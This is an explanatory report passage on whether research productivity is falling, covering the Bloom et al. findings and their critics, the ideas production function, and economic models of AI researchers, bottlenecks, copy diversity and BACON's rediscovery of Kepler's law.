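Finding and training exceptional people is slow, so rich countries have mostly taken the simpler route of hiring more researchers. American research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) examined computer chips, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole, and did not find the large speed-up in progress that would be expected if discoveries came in proportion to the number of researchers. The American Economic Review published the paper in 2020, and much later work on the question builds on it or disputes it.

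They define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers. The rate of progress is usually a percentage per year, such as the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. To get the effective number of researchers, they divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average pay of a male college graduate. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when graduates earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if it spends some of that money on microscopes. The method also gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less.

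### Moore's law

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. This growth rate, about 35% a year, stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers working on chips rose by a factor of 18. Since 18 times the effort produced the same growth rate, research productivity fell to one eighteenth of its 1971 level. The average yearly fall is (ln 18)/43, or nearly 7%, which halves productivity about every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, the extra researchers would have raised growth from 35% to 630% a year.

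The factor of 18 depends on which research one counts. In 1970 three-quarters of Intel's patents were in semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were, so a large part of its later spending had little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's R&D by its share of semiconductor patents, the fall in productivity shrank to a factor of 8. A broader measure gave a factor of 26, and no version came close to showing constant productivity.

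Moore's law is still the closest example of what Schumpeter predicted, that trained teams would produce innovation on schedule. The chip industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about 21 times in a row. Engineers knew the target in advance, and anyone could measure progress by counting transistors. Even so, each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

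| Measure of progress | Period | Effort multiplied by | Productivity divided by | Productivity change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | −6.8% |
| Corn yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | −9.9% |
| Corn yield (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 5.3 | 12 | −6.2% |
| Cotton yield (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 1.7 | 0.6 | +1.3% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 | −3.5% |
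| Years of life saved from cancer (all papers) | 1975–2006 | 3.5 | 1.2 | −0.6% |
| Years of life saved from cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 | −5.1% |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | −5.1% |

*Results from Bloom and colleagues. For cancer, the number of publications stands in for research effort.*

Cotton is the only crop or product in the table for which research productivity did not fall, and only on the broader measure of crop research. The evidence of decline is weaker for cancer than for chips. Cancer research productivity hardly changes if every paper counts as research effort, but falls almost fivefold if only clinical trials count. It also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell.

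A decline in one field, such as steam engines, wouldn't be surprising, and new fields may make up for it. To check this, the economists looked at the whole economy. They measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain, which should include the benefits of new industries. Total factor productivity growth slowed by a factor of less than two while research effort rose 23-fold. At this rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed.

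### What counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. For the same chips and researchers, productivity fell to one eighteenth if an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The second figure is so large because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971.

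The critics also found that the economists had measured progress in inconsistent units. For crops, the economists used percentage growth in yields, although yields had grown linearly. For medicine, they used years of life, on the grounds that life expectancy grows linearly. Their measure for the whole economy, total factor productivity, has a different problem: it can fall while technology improves. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although Italian technology had surely not regressed.

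In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues said that ideas have no natural unit and that they had focused on exponential growth because living standards grow that way. If a field needs ever more researchers just to improve by the same amount each year, improving by the same percentage each year must be harder still. They also asked whether anyone really believed that the same number of researchers, of constant quality, had worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005, and their critics don't believe it either.

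The reply supports the claim about growth but not the claim about ideas. The original paper partly concedes this by suggesting that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) counted ideas more directly in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked patents to the records of American companies from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of R&D had risen. They also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, companies now produce three times as many of these per R&D dollar as in 1977. The ratio of all patents to R&D rose by half at the average company, but it varied so much that one can safely conclude only that it didn't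 collapse.

Patents are also an imperfect measure, because they cover only some ideas and companies may file more of them for legal reasons. Fort and her co-authors reply that the link between a company's patents and its later growth hasn't weakened, as it should have if patents had come to represent less innovation. But the standard for a breakthrough is broad, since the top 5% of scores includes frozen foods as well as the telephone. A steady supply of such patents doesn't show that discoveries on the scale of the transistor haven't become harder to make.

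The dispute matters for anyone who hopes to add millions of artificial researchers. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by EIG, where Goldschlag works, points out that if ideas are the bottleneck, the economy needs more researchers. If they aren't, a country of geniuses could produce plenty of ideas that never spread beyond a few companies. That would disappoint economists, but the ideas could still count as discoveries even if nobody sold them.

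### The ideas production function

Economists describe the search for ideas with an equation:

dA/dt = α · S^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of existing ideas, dA/dt is the flow of new ones, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant.

The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, sets how much extra researchers add to the flow of new ideas at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the flow by only 41%, perhaps because several teams are working on the same thing. The exponent φ sets how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if they leave harder ones to be made.

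In 1990 the economist Paul Romer proposed a growth model, later recognized with a Nobel Prize, in which both exponents equal 1. A constant number of researchers then produces a constant percentage growth rate forever, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. The history of American research is hard to reconcile with this model. Bloom and colleagues keep λ at 1, and their estimates imply that φ is about 0.8 for chips and −2.4 for the whole economy. Surprisingly, chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all the cases where productivity fell and they could estimate φ. Each doubling of the transistor count lowers research productivity by only about 13%, but the industry went through 21 doublings, so the total decline was large.

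They chose λ = 1 partly because economists don't agree on its value. With λ at 0.75, productivity in chip research still falls, but by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%.

For anyone planning to copy researchers, though, λ matters a great deal, and the historical record says little about it. When researchers and ideas both grow steadily, the equation requires that

λ × growth of researchers = (1 − φ) × growth of ideas.

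For chips, the number of researchers grew by 6.8% a year and the number of transistors by 35%. The values λ = 1 and φ = 0.8 fit these numbers, but so do λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9. If the number of researchers rose tenfold overnight, the flow of ideas would rise tenfold with the first pair of values and about threefold with the second. Chip companies never hired that fast, so we can't tell from their history which pair is right.

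The patent data weakly suggest that λ is below 1. Fort and colleagues found that a 10% increase in a company's R&D was associated with about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more in the 2010s. Taken at face value, the later figure means that doubling a company's R&D yields about 39% more patents. But the economists don't claim that the spending caused the patents, and errors in the R&D data would make the response look weaker than it is. One company's returns can also differ from those of a whole field.

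### Why productivity might have fallen

The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* argues that this would happen naturally, without any failing in our culture or institutions. Romer himself said in 2018 that growth models need some form of diminishing returns, possibly from what he called the "fishing-out effect". The rise and fall of cancer research would be expected if new methods opened up a stock of discoveries that researchers then ran down. But all the explanations are meant to account for falling productivity, so the fall isn't evidence for this one over the others. New stocks of discoveries also keep opening up. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12% between the 1970s and the 2010s, while companies in information and professional services took over most of the rest.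 Machine researchers would use up the remaining easy discoveries sooner, unless they were also good at opening new fields.

Another possibility is that newcomers have more to learn before they reach the edge of a field. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Using American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century, he found that inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 or 0.7 years per decade and team size by about 17%. In related work, he estimated that Nobel laureates and great inventors began active research at about age 23 at the start of the century and about 31 at its end.

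Longer training could have other causes, such as a shortage of permanent jobs. Jones also found that inventors in fields with more to learn didn't start noticeably later than others, though they specialized more narrowly and worked in larger teams.

The burden seems too small to explain the whole decline. Starting at 31 instead of 23 shortens a career that ends at 65 from 42 years to 34, a loss of about a fifth. If teams grow by 17% a decade for 43 years and each team produces no more than before, output per person halves. Together these changes reduce productivity by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 18 for chips. This estimate is crude because it leaves out any harm from narrower expertise, but that harm would have to be large to explain the rest of the decline. Software could remove much of the burden, because a model has to be trained in a field only once and can then be copied. A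 single model can also cover a combination of fields that no human specialist has time to learn.

Average ability may have fallen too. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, according to EIG, and the most able people may already have been inventors. Suppose 1,000 researchers have two ideas each per decade, and a country hires 3,000 more who have half an idea each. The total rises from 2,000 to 3,500, but the average falls from 2 to less than 0.9, even though ideas are no harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), whose argument Fort and colleagues summarize, show that average productivity falls when people of varying ability increasingly choose research over other work. They conclude that the decline is temporary, since a country can't keep raising the share of its workers who do research.

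Bloom and colleagues think they have corrected for ability, because less able researchers should earn less and so count for less. This correction works only if pay closely follows ability, which Guzey and colleagues doubt. They cite Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, the year he co-founded Apple, only 22% more than the average male graduate. In a hypothetical calculation, they show that output per person could fall fourfold if the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability.

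Copies of one able model would all be equally able, so average ability would not fall as their number grew. But λ combines the effects of lower ability and duplicated work, and copying could make the duplication worse.

The last explanation is bad incentives. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen argued in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives* (2020) that once universities and funders began judging scientists by citations, scientists did better by doing incremental work in popular areas and avoiding projects that might fail. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, also count risk-averse organization among the barriers to progress. Some of the best evidence comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), in which Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found that biologists with long grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute,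 which tolerates early failure, wrote far more very highly cited papers than similarly accomplished biologists with ordinary federal grants. The institute chose whom to fund, however, so some of the difference may come from its skill at picking scientists.

Somebody still decides what a machine researcher works on and how to score it, even though it has no career to protect. If its owners reward results they can count quickly, a million machine researchers would repeat the same mistake on a larger scale. Wolf makes a similar complaint about training models on questions with known answers.

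Suppose that able machine researchers eliminated the burden of knowledge and the shortage of talent, raising research productivity fivefold. If productivity kept halving every 13 years, it would be back to its original level in about 30 years. In the ideas production function, the decline depends on how much people have already discovered, so faster progress would erase the gain sooner.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

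All these studies measure progress along a known scale, such as bushels per acre. A breakthrough often creates a new scale, and in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure that directly. Their CD index starts from the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors obsolete, so later authors cite it without citing the work it built on:

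CD = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n₂ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and n₃ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. If these are 6, 3 and 1, the index is 0.3. The index ranges from −1 to 1.

Across about 45 million papers, the average disruption index, measured five years after publication, fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. If this is right, the extra researchers produced almost no additional highly disruptive papers.

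But a paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anybody cites it, because the database lists no references that the citing paper could share. Vincent Holst and colleagues showed in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that such records were much more common in the early years, and that most of the papers did have references, which the database had missed. A plotting error had kept these scores of 1 out of the original charts, though not out of the averages. When Holst's team shuffled the citations at random, the decline still appeared, so it could not have come from a change in how scientists work.

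Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a statistically significant decline remains after the faulty records are removed, and said their critics' own database contains many more such records. They may be right that some decline remains. But reference lists have also become longer, which makes later papers more likely to cite one of the listed works and so lowers the index. The fall of more than 90% is not a reliable estimate, and the finding that the number of disruptive papers has stayed constant rests on the same index.

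### Is scientific genius extinct?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who had tested the chance model of multiple discoveries, argued in *Nature* in 2013 that scientific genius has probably died out. He reserved the word for scientists who found a discipline, as Galileo did with telescopic astronomy, or overturn one, as Darwin did. Simonton thought all the basic disciplines had been founded and that new ones, such as astrobiology, were only hybrids. He also thought most sciences had no crisis that called for a revolution, with theoretical physics as a possible exception. He didn't think scientists had become less intelligent, and suspected that a first-rate researcher now needs more raw intelligence than a genius did in the seventeenth century, because there is much more to master.

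The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar replied in Scientific American's *Is the age of scientific genius over?* that scientific revolutions don't have to concern the most fundamental level of nature. Biologists know much about molecules and about behavior but have no theory that connects them, and such a theory would be a revolution even if it contained no new particles or forces. He agreed that the era of lone experimenters is over, but thought a lone theorist might still explain what a huge collaboration had measured, somewhat as Darwin put together facts that others had collected. He also pointed to collective efforts such as Foldit, an online game in which players work out the shapes of proteins.

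Simonton's evidence about crises is weak because scientists are bad at foreseeing them. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that the grand underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established. His own earlier failure to detect the ether was one of the puzzles that special relativity resolved eleven years later. Simonton admitted that a single new genius would prove him wrong, but by his definition people could take decades to recognize one.

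His essay also gives two reasons for the extinction of genius, and they have opposite consequences for mass production. One is that research now takes more knowledge and labor than one person can provide. If so, a large number of well-informed machines could supply both. The other is that there are no more scientific foundations to overturn, in which case machines will not find any either, no matter how many copies a company runs.

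## An economic model of genius on demand

The evidence so far leaves it uncertain whether machines can do what the best scientists do. In *Genius on Demand* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, assume that machines can, taking Amodei's country of geniuses as given. They ask which questions a manager should send to it and what work would remain for people.

Agrawal and his co-authors use the mathematician John von Neumann as their example of a genius. He was given a puzzle in which two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride toward each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The quick solution is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Von Neumann answered instantly, and when the questioner guessed that he knew the trick, he said that he had summed the infinite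 series. For Agrawal and his co-authors, a genius is someone who can work out an answer from scratch. That is narrower than this report's meaning, since somebody else had set von Neumann the puzzle.

### Questions along a line

In the model, every question in a field is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and people know the answer only to the question in the middle. Neighboring questions tend to have similar answers, so the known answer is a worse guide to questions farther away. The answers follow a random walk along the line, so the expected squared error of a guess based on the known answer equals the question's distance d from the middle.

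Routine workers guess from the known answer. A perfect answer is worth 1, and an imperfect one loses value in proportion to its squared error, so on average a guess is worth

1 − d/q,

where q is the distance at which guessing becomes worthless. Beyond q, a routine worker does better to give no answer. A genius always finds the exact answer, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, so the answer is worth

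1 − ηd²,

where η (eta) measures how costly it is to create new knowledge. The economists assume that q is less than 0.5, so routine workers can't cover the whole line, and that η is at most 4, so human geniuses can.

The manager has plenty of routine workers but few geniuses, and should use the geniuses wherever they add most to what a routine worker would have achieved. Suppose q is 0.25 and η is 2 for human geniuses and 3 for somewhat less efficient AI geniuses:

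| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | Gain from using the human genius | AI genius | Human genius's lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Value of an answer in an invented example, worked out from the formulas of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb.*

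Before AI arrives, a genius adds little near the middle, because a routine worker is nearly right there. At the far ends nobody else can answer, but the effort uses up half the value. The gain is greatest at a distance of 0.25, exactly where routine workers become useless. If there are enough geniuses for a fifth of the questions, they should take those between about 0.22 and 0.32 from the middle, on both sides. Routine workers take everything closer, and the outermost 35% of questions go unanswered. (If η is greater than 1/(2q²), the best place for a genius is slightly inside the edge instead.)

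An unlimited supply of AI geniuses then becomes available. The human geniuses' lead over AI equals the difference between the two values of η multiplied by d², so it grows with distance. The manager therefore moves the human geniuses to the ends of the line, at 0.4 and beyond, and gives AI the questions they left behind, along with those nobody used to answer. At first routine workers keep their questions, because contracts and organizations are slow to change. Once the manager can reassign everything, AI replaces these workers too, since it does at least as well as they do at every point on the line.

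### How much depends on the assumptions

Agrawal and colleagues write in their abstract that AI may completely displace routine workers if its efficiency approaches that of human geniuses, but their formula requires much less efficiency. AI does at least as well as routine workers everywhere if its η is no more than 1/q². In the example, that limit is 16, eight times the human figure. Because q is below 0.5, 1/q² is always above 4, so any AI that can cover the whole line displaces every routine worker.

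The result is so sweeping partly because the model leaves out the cost of computing. If each AI answer cost 0.1 more than a routine worker's, routine workers in the example would keep the 5% of questions closest to the middle. If it cost 0.5 more, they would keep about 28%, compared with 45% before AI.

Sending human geniuses to the furthest questions depends on a different assumption, that AI can answer those questions too. With an η of 8, AI would be useless beyond a distance of about 0.35. A human genius would then add 0.75 at that distance but only 0.5 at the ends of the line. The manager should therefore put human geniuses at the edge of what AI can do, just as they used to work at the edge of what routine workers could do.

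The assumptions that matter most for whether breakthroughs can be mass-produced are that questions arrive from outside and that the manager already knows how far each one is from existing knowledge. Nobody has to find a good question, so Wolf's objection that AI won't ask the right ones doesn't arise. The model also assumes that answers are "ephemeral", meaning that they solve the problem at hand and add nothing to what everyone knows. It therefore leaves out breakthroughs. In real science, an answer far from existing knowledge can make the questions around it easy for ordinary researchers, which might justify sending a scarce genius there even at a great sacrifice.

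### Garicano's comment

The chapter is the first in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which also includes a comment on the chapter by the economist Luis Garicano. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) argues that we can't predict what will happen to workers from the low cost of AI alone. He asks what will be scarce once AI is abundant, and distinguishes three cases.

If there are more worthwhile problems than computers can handle, computing time is scarce, and people stay valuable because their work saves some of it. If there is more than enough computing power for every problem, and AI can work without people, computing time becomes worthless. Anyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the problems. But if every problem still needs a person to exercise judgment, take responsibility or do something physical, all the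 income goes to workers, and their wages move closer together.

The complete displacement of routine workers belongs to the second case. Garicano uses radiology as an example of the third. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 a program was beating radiologists on some benchmarks. But by 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at all-time highs, because real cases vary and somebody has to be liable for mistakes.

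Garicano also doubts that the number of problems is fixed. Somebody has to turn a messy need into a task that AI can attempt, by specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. He calls the expense of doing this the "packaging cost". Suppose an AI solves 80% of the problems it gets and each solution is worth 1. If packaging a problem costs 0.5, firms keep creating new ones until computing time is scarce again and its price reaches 0.3 per problem. If packaging costs 0.9, nobody creates new problems, and the machines run out of work.

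In science, packaging a problem is much the same as choosing one. Garicano assumes that every new problem takes the same effort to package, which may be roughly true of office work but is doubtful for research. An open conjecture in mathematics takes almost no effort, because a mathematician has already stated it and everyone agrees what would count as a proof. In the case of gene editing with CRISPR, by contrast, nobody posed the problem for 25 years. Cheap machine geniuses would probably start with problems of the first kind, and success on those would be weak evidence that they could find problems of the second kind.

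### What limits output once thinkers are cheap

Research also requires things other than thinking. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, another chapter of the book, treats a research project as a set of tasks and the rate of progress as an average of how much gets done at each. With an ordinary average, a huge improvement at one task raises the overall rate in proportion, but with a harmonic average (the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals), the slowest tasks largely determine the rate. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) gave the example of being infinitely good at half the tasks in cancer research and no better than before at the rest. The harmonic average of one and infinity is two, so progress only doubles.

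Jones's best evidence for the harmonic average comes from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found that it roughly described the median of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But they estimated it from differences between the people on a team, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation. He also points out that his computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. This is persuasive but limited evidence, and he concedes that progress in economics is hard to measure.

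About a third of American research spending goes on machines, materials and buildings. With a harmonic average, making all of these infinitely productive would make progress only 2.25 times as fast if people kept all the tasks they do now. If the machines also took over a quarter of people's tasks, progress would be 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90%, it would be up to 225 times as fast. Even with infinitely productive machines, a tenfold acceleration requires them to take over about half of people's tasks.

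The figure of 225 seems high given the claim that bottlenecks are severe. To see where most of it comes from, suppose a laboratory has 100 equally important tasks, with one person working on each. Machines take over 90 of the tasks and do them instantly at no cost. The laboratory moves its 100 people to the other ten tasks, so each has ten people and gets done ten times as fast. These tasks are also only a tenth of the original total, which gives another factor of ten, so progress is 100 times as fast. The remaining factor of 2.25 comes from improving the machines the laboratory already used.

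Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, starts from the same 90% and gets a speed-up of only ten. He uses Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a computer program will run if only part of it can be split among many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Take a project of 100 days, with 90 days of routine work and 10 days of insight. If the routine work takes no time at all, the project still takes 10 days and is ten times as fast. If the routine work becomes twenty times as fast, it takes 4.5 days, and the whole project takes 14.5 days, which is about seven times as fast.

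| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole project, if that share is 20 times as fast | Whole project, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times as fast | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

*Speed-ups worked out from Amdahl's law.*

Jones and Liang disagree about whether extra people help with the work that remains. In Jones's model, ten people finish a task ten times as fast as one. Liang thinks each scientific insight depends on the results of the one before, so hiring more thinkers doesn't speed up the work. The truth may well be in between. If ten people are only about three times as fast as one, because they duplicate each other's work, the imaginary laboratory speeds up about 32 times instead of 100.

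### Where does the 90% come from?

Liang's 90% is hypothetical, and he gives no source for it. He points out that the resulting tenfold speed-up matches Amodei's forecast of a century of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. This match doesn't independently support the 90%, since anyone who wanted to get Amodei's answer from Amdahl's law would have to choose a figure near it. The table shows that the ceiling on the speed-up is very sensitive to this choice, rising from 5 times at 80% to 100 times at 99%.

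It is also unclear what the 90% is a share of. Amdahl's law requires a share of the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps. A survey of how scientists spend their working hours would give a different number, because many of them work at the same time. Some routine work also wouldn't speed up when AI takes it over, because the laboratory and clinical delays that Amodei lists would remain, as Liang acknowledges.

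Another problem is the assumption that insight can't speed up. Liang himself says that a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could compress a year of insights into a few days. The ceiling of ten therefore holds only if people supply the insights, or if machines supply them no faster than people do. The arithmetic can't show whether machines can supply insights, which is the point in dispute.

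Liang's main conclusion is that human effort grows in proportion to the size of a task, and that better AI only lowers the ratio. He admits that this follows almost directly from his assumptions and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". The conclusion could fail if, for example, AI learns in the middle of a task or a machine can check the results, though he says somebody would still have to specify what to look for.

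One part of his argument relies less on these assumptions. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and doesn't notice its errors, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it almost never does. A project with many steps therefore needs either extremely reliable agents or frequent checks, and if people do the checking, they become the bottleneck.

Researchers also disagree about which task will be slowest. Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom on research productivity, writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people must still decide which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones thinks AI may be good at suggesting research directions, because it is trained on far more literature than any specialist could read, and he expects experiments to hold up progress. If experiments are the bottleneck, biology would speed up only modestly, while fields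 that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, could speed up enormously. On Charles Jones's view, even mathematics would still depend on people to judge what is worth proving.

### The arithmetic of copies

Amdahl's law limits how fast a single project can go, but not how many projects can run at once. Ten thousand copies of a machine scientist could work on ten thousand projects, each perhaps only ten times as fast as before. Copying the scientist is also easy, even if nobody can write down the rules it follows. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, call what such a model has learned "machine-tacit knowledge".

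The duplication parameter λ, the exponent on the number of researchers in the ideas production function, gives a rough idea of what the copies would add if nothing else changed:

| Researchers multiplied by | Ideas if λ = 0.5 | Ideas if λ = 0.75 | Ideas if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5.6 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |

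With λ at 0.5, a field with 10,000 times as many researchers produces 100 times as many ideas, so each researcher produces on average a hundredth as many as before. With λ at 0.75, the field produces 1,000 times as many. A hundredfold increase in discoveries would still be extraordinary, so copying would still have a point even with a low λ. But the cost of running each copy would matter a great deal, and the number of copies would greatly overstate what they would achieve.

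Nobody has measured λ for copies of a machine. The estimates for humans come from people with different training, interests and colleagues, and copies of one model may have more ideas in common. But copies don't compete for priority, and their owner can tell each one what the others are doing, which human rivals often try to hide.

If the copies do share the same taste, λ won't stay constant as their number grows. Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas within reach, and 1,000 people each pick one at random. As in Price's orchard, they will find about 632 different ideas. If 1,000 copies of a model also pick at random, but only from the 100 ideas that appeal to it, they will find almost all of those 100. A million more copies won't find any ideas outside that set.

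### Do copies think alike?

Researchers have found that language models' writing is repetitive, even across models from different companies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models, each of which answered the same open-ended requests 50 times. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models. If every model had its own range of ideas, they would all have come from one. Using models from several companies may therefore add less variety than one would hope.

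Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study judged similarity against answers to unrelated requests. Any two answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, even if people wrote them. They still found some extra similarity under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. They don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

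Direct comparisons between AI models and people generally favor people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools five sets of ideas, on tasks such as proposing new businesses and finding unusual uses for everyday objects, and reports that the models' ideas were significantly more alike than people's. The models known to have generated these ideas include GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now very old, and thinking of a business idea is not much like scientific research.

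For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers, worked out which earlier papers had probably inspired each one, and asked nine models for a new idea based on the same earlier papers. The need to connect separate lines of work was the main motivation for 12% of the human ideas and between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas.

Part of this difference may come from the models' instructions to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which encouraged them to make connections. The comparison is also between one model and thousands of scientists, any one of whom might look just as narrow alone, but that is the right comparison for someone planning to run thousands of copies of one model.

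A narrow range of ideas can be hard to notice because each idea may look good by itself. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can score well on the novelty of its individual ideas while the range of ideas across a research community shrinks.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of what extra copies add. They gave agents based on six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared them with papers human researchers published in 2026. To measure diversity, they split each idea into parts, such as its problem, motivation and approach, and checked how many of them also appeared in similar proposals from the same group. Rarer matches counted for more. Human papers scored 84% to 88%. Agents running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap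 model, scored 13% to 19% when they could choose their own topics.

The same model scored between 52% and 63% when the researchers assigned each agent a topic and let it see earlier proposals. Under the same arrangement, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 81% in one area, close to the human figure. So copies that choose for themselves seem to duplicate one another much more than people do, but an organizer can remove much of this duplication by dividing up the work. Zhong and colleagues drew the topics from the existing literature, roughly in proportion to how often each appeared there. This is a simple way to spread copies over established directions, but it doesn't help them find new ones.

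The agents' proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. Making the groups of agents up to 17 times as large did little to close this gap, and the match leveled off well below the human level. The agents often found the same problems as human researchers but rarely the same approaches.

A proposal for a breakthrough might match no human paper, so failing to match one isn't necessarily a fault. To check this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, so most of them were probably just weaker. But the experts were judging how likely each idea was to succeed, and people are least reliable at this when an idea is truly unusual, as Planck's reported advice to Einstein suggests.

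## Machines set to rediscover known laws, from BACON to the Einstein test

In a rediscovery test, researchers give a machine only what people knew before a historic discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Experts may fail to recognize a new idea that ought to change their field, but they can recognize a known discovery without waiting decades to learn whether it matters. Restricting the machine to earlier knowledge is hard because whoever prepares the test knows the answer and can give some of it away without noticing.

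### BACON and Kepler's third law

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and winner of the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics, argued from the 1960s onward that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving. In his view, scientists use rules of thumb to search through a huge number of possible hypotheses, much as chess players search through moves. If Simon was right, geniuses use the same mental processes as everyone else, and a programmer could write them down. From about 1977 Pat Langley, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, tested the idea with a series of programs called BACON, after Francis Bacon. Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow described them in *Scientific Discovery* (1987).

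The core of the program is three rules for finding laws in a table of numbers:

- If a quantity is the same in every row, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, calculate their product.

The table below shows these rules applied to each planet's average distance from the Sun (D, in multiples of Earth's distance) and its orbital period (P, in years).

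| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
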